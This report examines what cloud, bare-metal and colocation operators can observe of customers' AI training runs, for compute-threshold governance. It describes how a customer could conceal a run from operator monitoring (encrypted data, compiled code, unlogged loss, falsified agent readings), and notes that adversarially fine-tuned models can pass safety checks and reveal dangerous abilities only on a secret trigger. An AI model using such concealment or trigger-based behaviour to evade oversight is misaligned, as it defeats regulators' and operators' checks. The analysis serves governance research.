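# What operators can see of customers' AI workloads on managed platforms, virtual machines, bare metal and colocation

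## What are the four arrangements, and what does it mean for an operator to see a workload?

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips that work together for weeks or months. These chips, called accelerators, include graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them from NVIDIA, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). They need a building with a large power supply, cooling and fast network links. Many organisations that train models have no such building, so they pay to use someone else's. A workload is a computing task in which particular software runs on particular hardware, such as a training run. In this report, an operator is any company that supplies computing, servers or space to house servers to a customer running an AI workload.

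A customer can choose among four arrangements. In a managed training service, the customer submits a training job and the operator's software runs it. A GPU virtual machine is a software-defined computer, with GPUs attached, that the customer controls from the operating system up. A bare-metal server is a whole physical server leased to one customer, with no operator software beneath the customer's operating system. In colocation, the customer brings its own hardware and rents space, power, cooling and connections. How much the operator can learn about the workload depends heavily on the arrangement. The operator of a managed service receives a description of the job, while a colocation operator may know little more than how much electricity a row of the customer's cabinets draws.

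The standard reference, *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US standards agency, sorts cloud services by what the customer controls. The customer of a platform service controls only its applications and perhaps some settings around them, while the customer of an infrastructure service also controls the operating system and storage. A managed training service is a platform service. Virtual machines and bare-metal servers both count as infrastructure services, but they differ in whether the operator runs software underneath the customer's operating system, which matters for this report.

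Colocation falls outside that definition, because the customer does not draw on a pool of the operator's machines. The European Commission's energy-reporting regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), defines a colocation data centre as one where customers "install and manage their own" networks, servers and storage. It uses the term "co-hosting" for a data centre that supplies the computing equipment as well as the building.

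### The layers of an AI cluster

An AI cluster is a stack of layers. The bottom layer is the site, meaning the building and its electricity, cooling, locks and cameras. The building houses the servers. Each server holds ordinary processors (CPUs), several accelerators, memory, storage and network cards. It usually also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the main board that reports health and power and can restart the server. The network connects accelerators inside a server, servers across the cluster, and the cluster to the outside world.

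The software runs in layers above the hardware. A hypervisor, where there is one, divides a physical server into virtual machines and isolates them from each other. The operating system runs inside a virtual machine or directly on the server, together with the drivers that let programs use the GPUs. A training framework, such as PyTorch, runs on top of the operating system. It turns the customer's description of a model into small programs for the accelerators and synchronizes the servers. The top layer holds the training code, the data and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

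A single training step involves every layer. The framework takes a batch of data and schedules calculations. The GPUs multiply matrices, read and write their memory, and exchange results with GPUs in other servers, while the servers draw more power and give off more heat. This activity leaves traces at every layer, but the lower layers reveal less about the workload. The framework's logs can show the model's size and how well it is learning. The operating system lists the running programs and reports how busy each GPU is. Network switches count bytes, and the building's meter shows only kilowatts.

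The four arrangements cut the stack at different heights:

| Layer | Managed training service | GPU virtual machine | Bare-metal server | Colocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site, power, cooling | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Servers and accelerators | Operator | Operator | Operator | Customer |
| Network between servers | Operator | Operator | Operator | Customer |
| Hypervisor | Operator, if present | Operator | None | Customer, if present |
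| Operating system | Operator | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Training framework | Shared | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Code, model and data | Customer, through the operator's software | Customer | Customer | Customer |

One company can appear in several columns. Under its *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, manages everything from the virtualisation layer down when it rents out a virtual machine, and the customer manages the guest, meaning the operating system and programs inside. For what AWS calls abstracted services, such as S3 storage, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform.

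A customer who rents a whole server may still have the operator's hypervisor on it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what operators could do for AI regulators, describes two options for a server with a single tenant. The operator can keep a hypervisor on the server for security, network configuration and management, or it can provide bare metal and leave all the software to the customer. Even with bare metal, the operator still controls its own network.

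Actual products also mix features from different columns of the table. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPU clusters, runs them on bare metal with no hypervisor, but it also maintains the operating system image and the GPU drivers on each server, and customers choose among published versions. A separate processor on each server's network card runs its own Linux system, filters traffic and exports logs and metrics. The clusters also come with CrowdStrike, a security program, by default. Crusoe, a competitor, likewise lists the layers between the infrastructure and the customer's workload as shared, with different owners for individual components. A product sold as "bare metal" therefore has no hypervisor, but the operator may still control the operating system, which the customer would control on a bare-metal server in the table's strict sense. Control of the operating system is probably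 a better guide to how much the operator can see than the absence of a hypervisor.

A run can also involve more than one operator. For example, a company that leases out GPU servers may rent space in a colocation building. The building's owner and the server company then have different information about the run.

### Could see, does collect, may use

Charts of this kind are mainly meant to show who patches and secures what. They are also a rough guide to visibility, since a company can usually measure a layer that it runs. But they don't fully answer three questions that people often confuse: what the operator could technically observe, what it actually collects, and what contract and law let it do with that data.

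An operator has up to three technical sources of information about a workload. Its control plane, the systems that create, change, bill for and delete resources, holds records of what the customer ordered and when. Out-of-band telemetry comes from separate management hardware, such as the BMC, and doesn't depend on the customer's operating system. In-band telemetry comes from software inside that operating system. It gives the most detail about the GPUs, but the operator must have a program there. A colocation operator normally has none of the three for the customer's servers, because it neither allocates nor manages them. EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European data centre industry's trade association, likewise states that colocation operators neither own nor have access to their clients' computing equipment.

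Operators don't routinely measure everything they could. GPUs contain performance counters, which tally the instructions that a chip executes. Counters that separate calculations by numerical precision would measure almost directly how much computing a customer had done, and existing tools can read them if the operator has software in the right place. But Heim and colleagues describe this degree of telemetry on an individual customer as unusual, and say that an operator would need to set out clear policies for it in its terms of service.

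The gap between what an operator can do and what it is permitted to do is wider for customer content, meaning the customer's code, data and model weights. An operator that runs the storage system and holds the encryption keys could open the files. Heim and colleagues report that operators do not do so without permission unless they have to keep the cluster healthy or the law compels them. CoreWeave similarly limits employee access to customer data to critical operations. Those are promises about conduct, whereas AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*, a page on government access to data, describes technical controls that can keep out even AWS. A customer that uses such controls limits what the operator can see, whatever the contract permits.

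Operators have more freedom with service metadata, the records they create by providing the service, such as machine type, hours used and bytes sent. The August 2023 version of Google Cloud's privacy notice separated Customer Data, which customers provide for processing, from Service Data, which Google collects or generates while running the service and which includes account details and billing records. However, Google defined Service Data as personal information, and a GPU's power draw is not clearly personal information. Privacy notices may therefore barely cover some of the measurements most useful for spotting a training run.

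US law also limits when service providers can hand over data. The Stored Communications Act protects the customer records and content they hold, with exceptions such as a search warrant for content. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil liberties group, objected that a proposed federal reporting rule for cloud companies did not account for those protections.

*Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, also argues that courts may treat an operator as an agent of the government if it has no independent purpose for monitoring customer data. The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches would then apply. By that reasoning, an operator that already measures power and traffic to keep its machines working properly is less likely to be treated as a government agent than one that starts measuring because a regulator asked.

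### Five kinds of data

Heim and colleagues sorted the data that operators might hold into five categories and judged which of them operators already collect:

| Category | Examples | Already collected? | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing-related | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
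| Cluster-level | Power consumption, traffic between servers | Yes, for health monitoring and maintenance | In part, probably at a cost in performance |
| Node-level (one server) | How busy the accelerator's cores and memory are | By some operators | In part, probably at a cost in performance |
| Workload-level | Code, data, training settings | No | Depends on the method of checking |

Customer information helps an operator establish who the customer is. Billing, cluster and node data help with workload classification, which means inferring from indirect measurements what kind of job is running, such as training or inference (using a finished model to answer requests). They also help the operator estimate how much computing the job used. Only workload-level data would show whether a customer had trained on a particular dataset or run a particular safety test, and Heim and colleagues found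 that operators typically cannot, by design, inspect or keep such data.

They concluded that operators can probably recognise large-scale training and estimate its size from data already widely available to them. That is a judgement about feasibility, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) treats the matter as less settled, listing both the classification and the verification of computing workloads as unsolved problems.

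The evidence about what operators collect is fairly limited. It comes from six interviews with large and smaller commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024, and from public information and the privacy policies of AWS, CoreWeave, FluidStack, Google Cloud, Lambda Labs and Microsoft. Heim and colleagues call this sample representative, but six interviews cannot show how common a practice is across the industry, and they are now almost three years old. Privacy policies deal mainly with personal data, so they are a weak source on machine measurements. No major provider publishes exactly how it measures usage for billing.

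The paper's appendix also includes caveats that its summary omits. The summary lists cluster-level data as already collected, but according to the appendix, only "some" providers collect power draw and traffic between servers. The appendix also marks core use, memory use and performance counters as difficult to collect on bare metal.

Heim and colleagues had mainly infrastructure services in mind, and to a lesser extent platform services, so their five categories and findings do not apply unchanged to managed platforms and colocation. A customer who submits a job to a managed training service may hand over training settings with it, so describing those settings as "not collected" is too strong there. In colocation, the customer buys the GPUs elsewhere, so the operator has no GPU order to look up, and a category that the paper treats as universal may be missing.

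### Why regulators want to know

Governments have begun to impose duties on developers based on the size of their training runs. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as additions or multiplications). They must meet transparency and incident-reporting requirements, with penalties of up to $1 million for violations. Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, applied the same threshold to determine which developers had to report to the US government.

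A regulator has to take a developer's word for the size of its run or find someone else who can check it, and the operator is the obvious candidate. Heim and colleagues pointed out that the executive order specified no method for verifying what developers reported. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues more generally that without visibility into how customers use computing power, nobody can verify or enforce a threshold or a reporting requirement.

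The rule that CDT criticised, which the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, went further and placed a duty on the operator. A cloud company would have had to report whenever it had "knowledge" of a transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large model with potential for malicious cyber use. How much an operator would know, and so have to report, depends on the arrangement. A managed training service could easily see a training run that would be almost invisible to a colocation provider.

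### One training run, four ways

Suppose a customer trains one model on 4,096 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, in 512 servers of eight, for 60 days. That comes to 245,760 GPU-days, or about 5.9 million GPU-hours. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days if the chips average 34% of their peak speed. The customer's run uses about 1/22 of that chip time, so it falls well short of the 10^26 threshold. An operator can establish this if it knows the type and number of chips and the dates, because it can then calculate a compute ceiling, the most operations the customer could have run. Without any of this information, it cannot rule out a larger run.

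For the same training run, the customer asks the operator for something different under each arrangement. With a managed training service, the customer submits a job that asks for 512 eight-GPU machines. With virtual machines, it starts 512 of them and installs its own training software. With bare metal, it rents 512 physical servers for two months and controls their operating systems. In colocation, it buys the servers, has them delivered to the operator's building and signs a contract for enough space, power and cooling to run them. The code, the data and the finished model are the same in all four cases. A regulator would want to know who the customer is, how many chips it used and for how long, whether it was training a model or serving one, and perhaps what data the model was trained on.

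## What does the operator of a managed training service see?

A managed training service starts each job from a written request, which is the operator's first view of the workload. Amazon (SageMaker), Microsoft (Azure Machine Learning) and Google all publish the format they expect. Google called its service Vertex AI until April 2026, when it moved the service into a larger product, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

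On all three, a customer usually packs its training program into a container image, which bundles the program with the software it depends on. The operator's systems copy the image onto servers, run it, save the result and release the servers.

### The job request

AWS's *CreateTrainingJob*, Google Cloud's *CustomJobSpec* and the equivalent reference from Microsoft list the fields that a customer can fill in:

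| | Amazon SageMaker | Google custom job | Azure Machine Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Container image, or one of Amazon's own algorithms | Container image, or a Python package that runs in Google's image | Command, software environment and a folder of source code |
| Machines | Type and number | Machine type, accelerator type and number, number of copies | Name of a cluster and number of servers |
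| Training settings | Up to 100 hyperparameters | Command-line arguments and environment variables | Values inserted into the command |
| Training data | Up to 20 sources, with their storage locations | No field of its own, though the customer can attach a file system | Path to a file or folder |
| Output | Storage location | Storage location | Storage location, which Azure picks by default |
| Time limit | In seconds | Seven days unless the customer changes it | In seconds |

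Hyperparameters are the settings of a training run, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the model's weights.

The customer that wants 4,096 H100s for 60 days could request 512 machines of type a3-highgpu-8g on Google's service, each with eight H100s. It would also have to raise the time limit from seven days to sixty, or split the run into a series of shorter jobs. Google would know the size of the planned run from the customer's own figures before training started.

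AWS requires only a job name, an output location and a role, which is a set of permissions that lets SageMaker act for the customer. SageMaker uses the role to read the input data, download the image, save the finished model and publish logs. The fields for the program and the machines are formally optional, but an ordinary job can't run without them. They are probably optional because AWS now uses the same request for "serverless" jobs, where the customer doesn't choose servers. Even in an ordinary job, a customer can leave the hyperparameters field empty and write the same settings into its program.

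### What the operator records while the job runs

AWS adds its own records to the customer's description of the job. *DescribeTrainingJob* lists the start and end times, the reason for any failure, the location of the finished model and each stage the job went through, such as waiting for capacity, downloading data, training and uploading. It also gives the billable seconds, which AWS multiplies by the number of servers to calculate the bill. AWS can calculate an upper limit on the job's compute from the bill and the machine type, without looking inside the container.

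The service also measures how heavily the job uses the machines. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI metrics in Amazon CloudWatch*, AWS's monitoring service, CloudWatch, receives readings of processor, GPU, GPU-memory and disk use for the customer's container every minute and keeps the statistics for 15 months. The 60-day run would produce 86,400 readings of each measure for each server. If the customer submits the job through SageMaker's Python toolkit, AWS also samples these measures and network use every half second, though the request format includes an option to turn this profiling off. An operator of rented virtual machines would usually need a monitoring agent inside the customer's system to get comparable readings.

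These percentages show how busy a GPU was rather than how many operations it performed, so AWS would still have to estimate the amount of computing. AWS has to hold the figures to show them to the customer, but this doesn't mean that anybody at AWS looks at them.

The loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are, instead reaches AWS through the training program's log. According to AWS's *Amazon CloudWatch Metrics for Monitoring and Analyzing Training Jobs*, the program writes values such as its error and accuracy to the log, and SageMaker monitors the log and sends them to CloudWatch. In the request, the customer can give each metric a name and a text pattern for finding it. SageMaker can't get the loss this way if the program never prints it.

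### How much can a container hide?

A customer could therefore keep its model largely secret, even on a managed service. It could compile the training program, fix the number of layers and the learning rate inside it, and leave the hyperparameter field empty. It could encrypt the training data before uploading it and have the program decrypt it during the run. It could also give the job a meaningless name and not print the loss. The operator's control plane would then hold the address of a container image, some storage locations, the number and type of machines, and the time they ran. The operator could not tell from these records whether the program was training a model or using a finished one to process millions of documents, and would have to rely on GPU readings to distinguish the two.

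The operator could still inspect a custom container, because it runs the underlying operating system and has the customer's permission to download the image. It could open the image, read any code that isn't compiled or encrypted, and in principle copy the memory of the running program. But this would be a deliberate search of customer content, unlike reading the fields of a job request. When a customer uses a custom container, the operator of a managed service has no way to check the training data or the safety tests without such a search, much like the infrastructure operators that Heim and colleagues described.

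The size of a finished model is fairly hard to hide, because SageMaker saves the model to Amazon's storage, and a storage system has to record the size of the files it holds. A 140-gigabyte file, for example, suggests a model with about 70 billion weights, at two bytes per weight. This estimate is rough, because the file may also contain information for resuming training, and a determined customer could pad it.

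Most customers presumably don't go to this trouble, since they would lose the logs and charts that they are partly paying for. Microsoft's sample job for training an image classifier uploads a folder of source code and sets the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the data) in a plain-text command. A customer that picks one of Amazon's built-in algorithms runs a program that AWS supplied. Customers can largely control how much of the model design the operator sees, but they can't hide the machine count or the running time.

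### Clusters that the customer can log in to

AWS sees less when a customer uses SageMaker HyperPod, a cluster that AWS sets up and maintains and that the customer's engineers can log in to. The engineers can start programs through the cluster's scheduler, such as Slurm, without sending AWS a separate request for each training run. AWS still knows how many machines of each type the cluster contains and how long the customer has had them, but it doesn't automatically receive an image, a list of hyperparameters or a data location.

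AWS also offers monitoring here, but the customer must first configure an observability package. An AWS-hosted monitoring service then receives Slurm figures such as the number of jobs, their states and the state of each server, according to AWS's *Exported metrics reference*. AWS would learn little about the model or the data from these figures, because they describe a queue of jobs.

AWS bills each ordinary SageMaker job separately, but a HyperPod cluster may run dozens of experiments, a large training run and some inference in the same month. The cluster's total hours give only an upper limit on the compute they used together. To find out how much went into one model, AWS would need the scheduler's records and would have to trust that the customer had labelled its jobs sensibly.

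### When the operator's own code does the training

With a fine-tuning interface, the customer chooses an existing model and supplies examples, and the operator's code, rather than a training program supplied by the customer, adjusts the model's weights. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a process in which the customer uploads a file of at least ten prompts with the answers it wants, then names a base model and a training method. OpenAI runs the training and saves a full copy of the model after each epoch, keeping the last three. OpenAI knows the model's design because it built the model. It receives every example in readable form, and its own software calculates the loss.

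OpenAI is closing this service. New organisations lost access on 7 May 2026 and inactive organisations on 2 July, and the remaining customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Customers' existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

Other operators still work this way. AWS's serverless jobs specify a base model and a customisation technique, and AWS's record of a job can include the current training step and the number of tokens billed. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The model and the token count allow a much closer estimate of computing than chip-hours do. By a common rule of thumb, ordinary training takes about six operations per weight per token. Tuning all the weights of a 70-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens would then take around 4 × 10^19 operations. The 10^26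 threshold in California's law is over two million times higher. So the jobs that the operator sees most fully are usually far too small for a compute threshold to matter.

Tinker, from the AI company Thinking Machines, divides the work differently. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) reported that the service schedules the work, allocates GPUs and handles saved copies for open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), including Qwen-235B. The customer keeps the training loop, in a Python script that runs on an ordinary processor. Thinking Machines offers the script a small set of calls:

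- `forward_backward` runs the model on a batch of examples and works out how each trainable weight should change.
- `optim_step` applies the changes.
- `sample` makes the model generate text.

Thinking Machines therefore knows the base model and has to receive each batch in a form that the model can process. But the customer doesn't need to hand over its dataset as a single file, and it can keep its tests of the finished model in its own script. This matters most for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training rewards the good ones. With Tinker, the customer can keep the code that scores the answers on its own machine. Customers who use Google's reinforcement tuning for its Gemini models, which Google Cloud added to its web console as a preview in September 2026, have to provide either that code or a second model that does the scoring. A scoring rule shows quite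 directly what the customer wants its model to do, so Google may learn more about a job's purpose than Thinking Machines would.

| What the operator can see without a special search | Customer's own container | Managed cluster with login | Fine-tuning interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model design | Only what the customer puts in readable fields or code | Little or nothing | Fully known, since the operator runs the base model |
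| Training data | Usually its location | Not necessarily even its location | The examples themselves |
| Loss | If the customer's program logs it | If the customer exports it | Generally yes, since the operator runs the training calculations |
| Machines and time | Per job | Per cluster | Per job, and sometimes the token count |

### Screening the data and the tuned model

Operators of fine-tuning interfaces receive the customer's training examples. Microsoft and OpenAI also run automated checks on those examples and on the resulting model.

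Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covered GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the Azure OpenAI service, describes two checks. Before training, software scans the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. After training, Microsoft's software holds simulated conversations with the tuned model and measures how often it produces harmful answers in the same four categories. If the rate is too high, the customer can't deploy the model. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails either check, and customers can't change the thresholds. If a customer pauses a job, Microsoft runs a safety evaluation on the resulting checkpoint before making it deployable.

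OpenAI tests a tuned model in 13 categories, including harassment, illicit advice, propaganda and several kinds of sexual and self-harm content. Each category has its own pass mark. If the model fails too many examples in any category, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories the model failed. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, such testing applies to all fine-tuned models.

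OpenAI also screens the training file. In a post on the company's forum, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer reported that a file was rejected for containing "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", although OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged none of the examples. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a new model failed safety evaluations after being trained with identical settings on a dataset that had passed before. According to a reply, OpenAI had since rolled out an update to stop this from happening again. These are only two complaints, but they suggest that the operator's checks differ from the tools it gives customers and can change without much notice.

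This screening would probably be of little help to a regulator worried about dangerous models. The categories are those of content moderation. Instructions for making a weapon might fall under OpenAI's "illicit" heading, but neither company's list has a category for skill at cyberattacks or biology as such. A careful attacker can also get past both checks, even if the operator can read every training example. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) points out that a dataset can look completely innocuous, and that the tuned model can behave well under evaluation and show its dangerous abilities only when given a trigger that the attacker knows.

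The request references from AWS, Google and Microsoft describe no comparable screening for custom containers. AWS lets customers request a health check, but it covers the infrastructure, not content. The closest equivalent is a warning in an older AWS reference that SageMaker would reject a job if it detected passwords or other credentials in the hyperparameters. The current version drops that warning and makes customers responsible for any secrets they enter there.

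### What contracts and encryption change

Operators that read training data for one purpose generally promise not to use it for others. Microsoft promises not to train generative foundation models on customers' prompts, outputs or training data without permission, and not to use the data to improve its own or others' products without explicit permission. Tuned models are for the customer's exclusive use. Microsoft also treats model inputs and outputs as customer content, with the same protection as documents and email.

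These promises are compatible with the screening, which Microsoft presents as part of providing the fine-tuning service. They limit the purposes for which Microsoft may use the data, but still allow its software to read it. They also bar Microsoft from passing the data on, so when a customer tunes an OpenAI model on Azure, Microsoft's systems can read the training examples, but OpenAI gets neither the examples nor the logs.

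Under the preview policy, Microsoft doesn't store training data in connection with its screening evaluations, and the only lasting result of the model check is whether the customer may deploy the model. Microsoft might therefore later have a record of its decision on a tuned model but not of the answers that led to it.

Operators use the service metadata they collect for billing, marketing, service analysis, optimisation and legal obligations, according to Heim and colleagues. This is a much wider range of purposes than Microsoft allows itself for training data. Thinking Machines seems to make a similar distinction through ownership. According to Hall's summary of the terms at Tinker's launch, in *Tinker Terms Readiness Checklist*, customers own their datasets and tuned models, and the company owns the usage data. The company also takes a limited licence to use datasets and models to provide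 the service and comply with the law, and it can access or remove content to protect the service. Hall's summary is second-hand and covers an early version of the terms, and Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* has a revision date of 10 January 2026.

Some fields of a job request are hard to place on either side of this line. A learning rate looks like customer content because it is part of the customer's method, but it also becomes part of the operator's record of the job, along with the machine type and the hours. AWS tells customers to keep secrets out of hyperparameters, environment variables and tags, which suggests that they should treat these fields as less private than their stored files. Anyone who wanted operators to report on training runs from "metadata alone" would need to decide whether these fields count as metadata.

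Encryption limits only some of what the operator can see. In a SageMaker request, the customer can name encryption keys for the servers' disks and for the finished model. If the customer controls those keys, it can withdraw permission to use them after the run, and anyone without that permission can then no longer read the stored files. During the run, however, Amazon's systems have to use the keys because the training program has to read the data. The customer can also encrypt the traffic between servers, though this reduces speed somewhat. This encryption hides what the servers send each other from anyone watching the network, but it doesn't hide how long they run or how busy they are.

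Another SageMaker setting, network isolation, blocks the container from making outside connections, but SageMaker itself still carries the data in and the model out. The setting protects the customer against a program that leaks data, but does little to limit what AWS could see.

A customer that brings its own container can also encrypt its data before upload and give the key only to its own program. The operator then can't read the stored files, although the decrypted data still passes through the memory of servers that the operator controls. Customers of fine-tuning interfaces can't do this, because the operator's own code has to process the examples.

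## What can the host of a rented GPU virtual machine see from outside it?

An operator that hosts virtual machines receives no job requests from the customers who rent them, and it normally has no software inside their operating systems. What it can learn therefore depends on which parts of the server its own software and hardware still handle.

### How a hypervisor divides a server

A hypervisor gives each virtual machine a share of the server's processors and memory. The guest (the customer's operating system and programs) runs most of its instructions directly on the processor, and control returns to the hypervisor only for certain events, such as when a processor core is idle. The hypervisor also controls the tables that translate the guest's memory addresses into real locations in the server's memory chips, and the guest can't reach any location that isn't listed in them.

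AWS calls its version the Nitro System. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the hypervisor receives commands such as start and stop, divides up the processors and memory, and assigns devices to virtual machines. Networking and storage run on separate Nitro Cards, small computers inside the same server. A card can present itself as many devices, so each guest gets its own. Data moves directly between the guest and the card.

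The hypervisor gives the virtual machine an entire GPU, an arrangement called passthrough. NVIDIA's driver runs inside the virtual machine and writes commands directly to the GPU, which reads the virtual machine's memory directly. A hardware unit in the server prevents the GPU from accessing anyone else's memory. The hypervisor sets this up when the virtual machine starts, then takes no part in the calculations because checking every command would slow them down.

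Because of passthrough, the host can see more of the guest's network and disk activity than of its GPU activity. The operator can count network and storage traffic because it goes to equipment the operator runs, whereas the GPU's calculations begin and end inside the guest.

AWS has to pass the full GPU into the instance (its word for a virtual machine), so most GPU errors "aren't directly visible" to the virtualisation software, according to Ragab's *Capturing GPU Telemetry on the Amazon EC2 Accelerated Computing Instances*. NVIDIA's GPUs report faults to the driver as numbered "Xid" events. Xid 48, for example, is a hardware memory fault, while 13 and 31 often come from a mistake in the customer's program. Ragab asks customers who hit one of these errors to contact AWS Support with the machine's ID and the Xid number, which suggests that AWS does not routinely record the number.

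### What the host measures by default

AWS's *CloudWatch metrics that are available for your instances* lists measurements that EC2, Amazon's virtual machine service, takes without any help from the guest: processor use, the number and size of disk reads and writes, bytes and packets sent and received, and the results of basic health checks. Most cover five minutes at a time, or one minute if the customer turns on detailed monitoring.

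EC2 measures processor use as the share of physical processor time it spends running the virtual machine, including some of EC2's own work, so its figure can differ from the one shown by the guest's tools. Google Cloud publishes one figure from the hypervisor and another from inside the virtual machine, and warns that they may not match.

AWS states that EC2 has no metrics for how much memory the operating system is using or how full its disks are. The host sets how much memory the virtual machine gets, such as two terabytes, but the guest operating system decides which programs use it. The hypervisor can't distinguish a page of memory that holds training data from one that the guest has just freed, unless it reads the guest's own records. Similarly, the host can count the blocks written to a disk, but the guest keeps the index of which blocks hold current files.

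A host can get a figure for a virtual machine's memory use if the provider builds a way for the guest to report it. Microsoft, for example, includes the memory available inside an Azure virtual machine among its standard metrics, although it tells customers that measurements of the guest's operating system generally require an agent.

AWS's list also includes one measure of GPU activity, power use as a percentage of the maximum. EC2 provides it only on some types of GPU machine, and the customer doesn't have to install anything. This measure qualifies Ragab's statement, which concerned errors and used the older A100 GPU as its example. Passthrough keeps the hypervisor out of the flow of commands to the GPU, but a server can have other ways to read the GPU's sensors. If a GPU draws close to its maximum power for weeks, the host can be fairly sure that it is under heavy load, but can't tell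 from the power reading what it is computing.

These lists cover only what AWS shows to customers. AWS's control plane also receives operational telemetry from its servers, and AWS doesn't publish a full inventory of it. A metric's absence from these lists is therefore only weak evidence that AWS doesn't have it.

The host can draw some conclusions from disk and network traffic. A training program regularly saves a copy of the model so it can resume after a failure, and each save of a large model causes a burst of disk writes. Machines that serve a finished model mostly load it once and then send out answers. However, the eight GPUs inside one server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, and this traffic never reaches the network card, so the host could learn little from a single eight-GPU machine. With hundreds of machines, it could at least see how much data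 they sent each other.

### What an agent inside the guest adds

A monitoring agent is a program that runs in the guest, asks the GPU driver for readings and sends them out. The readings that AWS's CloudWatch agent can collect, according to AWS's *Collect NVIDIA GPU metrics*, include:

- GPU utilisation
- GPU memory in use and free
- power draw in watts
- temperature
- the clock speeds of the processing units and the memory.

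Utilisation here means the share of time in which at least one program was running on the GPU, so a GPU could show 100% while most of its arithmetic units were idle. Power draw and clock speed give a better idea of how hard the GPU was working, and memory use gives a rough idea of how large a model it might hold.

The customer has to install all this. In Ragab's instructions, the customer gives the machine permission to send data to CloudWatch, then logs in, installs the agent, writes a file listing the measurements it wants and restarts the agent. The machine also needs NVIDIA's driver, and AWS tells customers to check that it has an outbound connection. A customer with many machines can use AWS's Systems Manager to install the agent on all of them.

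To record Xid errors, the customer also runs a small script that copies the driver's error messages from the system log to a file, which the agent sends to AWS. The agent can send other log files too. If the customer set it to send its training log, AWS would receive the loss and anything else the training program wrote there.

Customers control the operating system, so they can also stop the agent, remove it or change what it sends. They could also invent the readings, because the permission in Ragab's example lets software on the machine publish any numbers. A regulator could use agent data to learn about customers who cooperate, but would need another method to catch a customer who wanted to hide a training run.

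Most customers have no reason to falsify anything. They want to find broken GPUs quickly, since one failure can hold up a job that runs on thousands of them. Providers also make monitoring easy by building it into ready-made systems. According to abhijithmp and Ketkar's *GCE GPU monitoring guide* (GCE is Google's virtual machine service), Google sets up NVIDIA's monitoring program, DCGM, in advance on GPU machines that customers create through two of its cluster tools. What the host can see probably depends more on which operating system image the customer starts from than on any deliberate decision about privacy.

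### Can the host read the guest's memory?

A hypervisor controls the tables that map a guest's memory, so ordinary virtualisation does not prevent it from reading that memory. Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system. AWS removed that access, while Google built a security product that reads guest memory from the hypervisor.

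#### AWS's Nitro System

AWS states that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host, read the memory of a virtual machine or read data on its encrypted disks. Staff who maintain the servers must use a limited set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data, and AWS logs every use. The hypervisor has no command line and no network connection of its own. The keys that encrypt disks and network traffic exist in readable form only inside the Nitro Cards.

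This design makes rare faults harder for AWS to diagnose. Its engineers can't examine a production server while it is running, so they have to work with the customer to reproduce the fault on separate test hardware. A company that wanted to keep secret access would probably not accept that inconvenience, but this is only indirect evidence that AWS has none.

AWS also hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the design. Its report, *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), assessed seven claims, including that employees can't log in to hosts, that administrative commands can't reach customer content, and that hosts run only tested and signed software. It concluded that the design fully supported all seven.

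The review was much narrower than the phrase "independent affirmation" in Liguori's title suggests. Redford and Kuan interviewed several senior Nitro engineers and read documents that AWS supplied. They did no hands-on testing, and their scope excluded the hypervisor's code, the Nitro Cards and the physical security of the data centres. They said they could not confirm that AWS had built the system as designed. The review is decent evidence that AWS intended to shut its own staff out and had a coherent plan for doing so, but it provides little evidence about whether the code contains mistakes.

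AWS has since addressed part of that gap with a new hypervisor component, released in June 2026, that controls all access to a virtual machine's memory. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi reports that AWS has proved mathematically that this component keeps a guest's private data from anyone without authorisation. The proof is 330,000 lines long, all checked by computer, according to Wilson's *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (2026). It covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. AWS plans to let outsiders inspect the code and the proof.

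The new component runs on machines with AWS's own Graviton5 processors. AWS's H100 machines use AMD processors, so the proof doesn't yet cover the machines a customer would rent for the 4,096-GPU run. Wilson says the ban on operator access does extend to AI accelerators.

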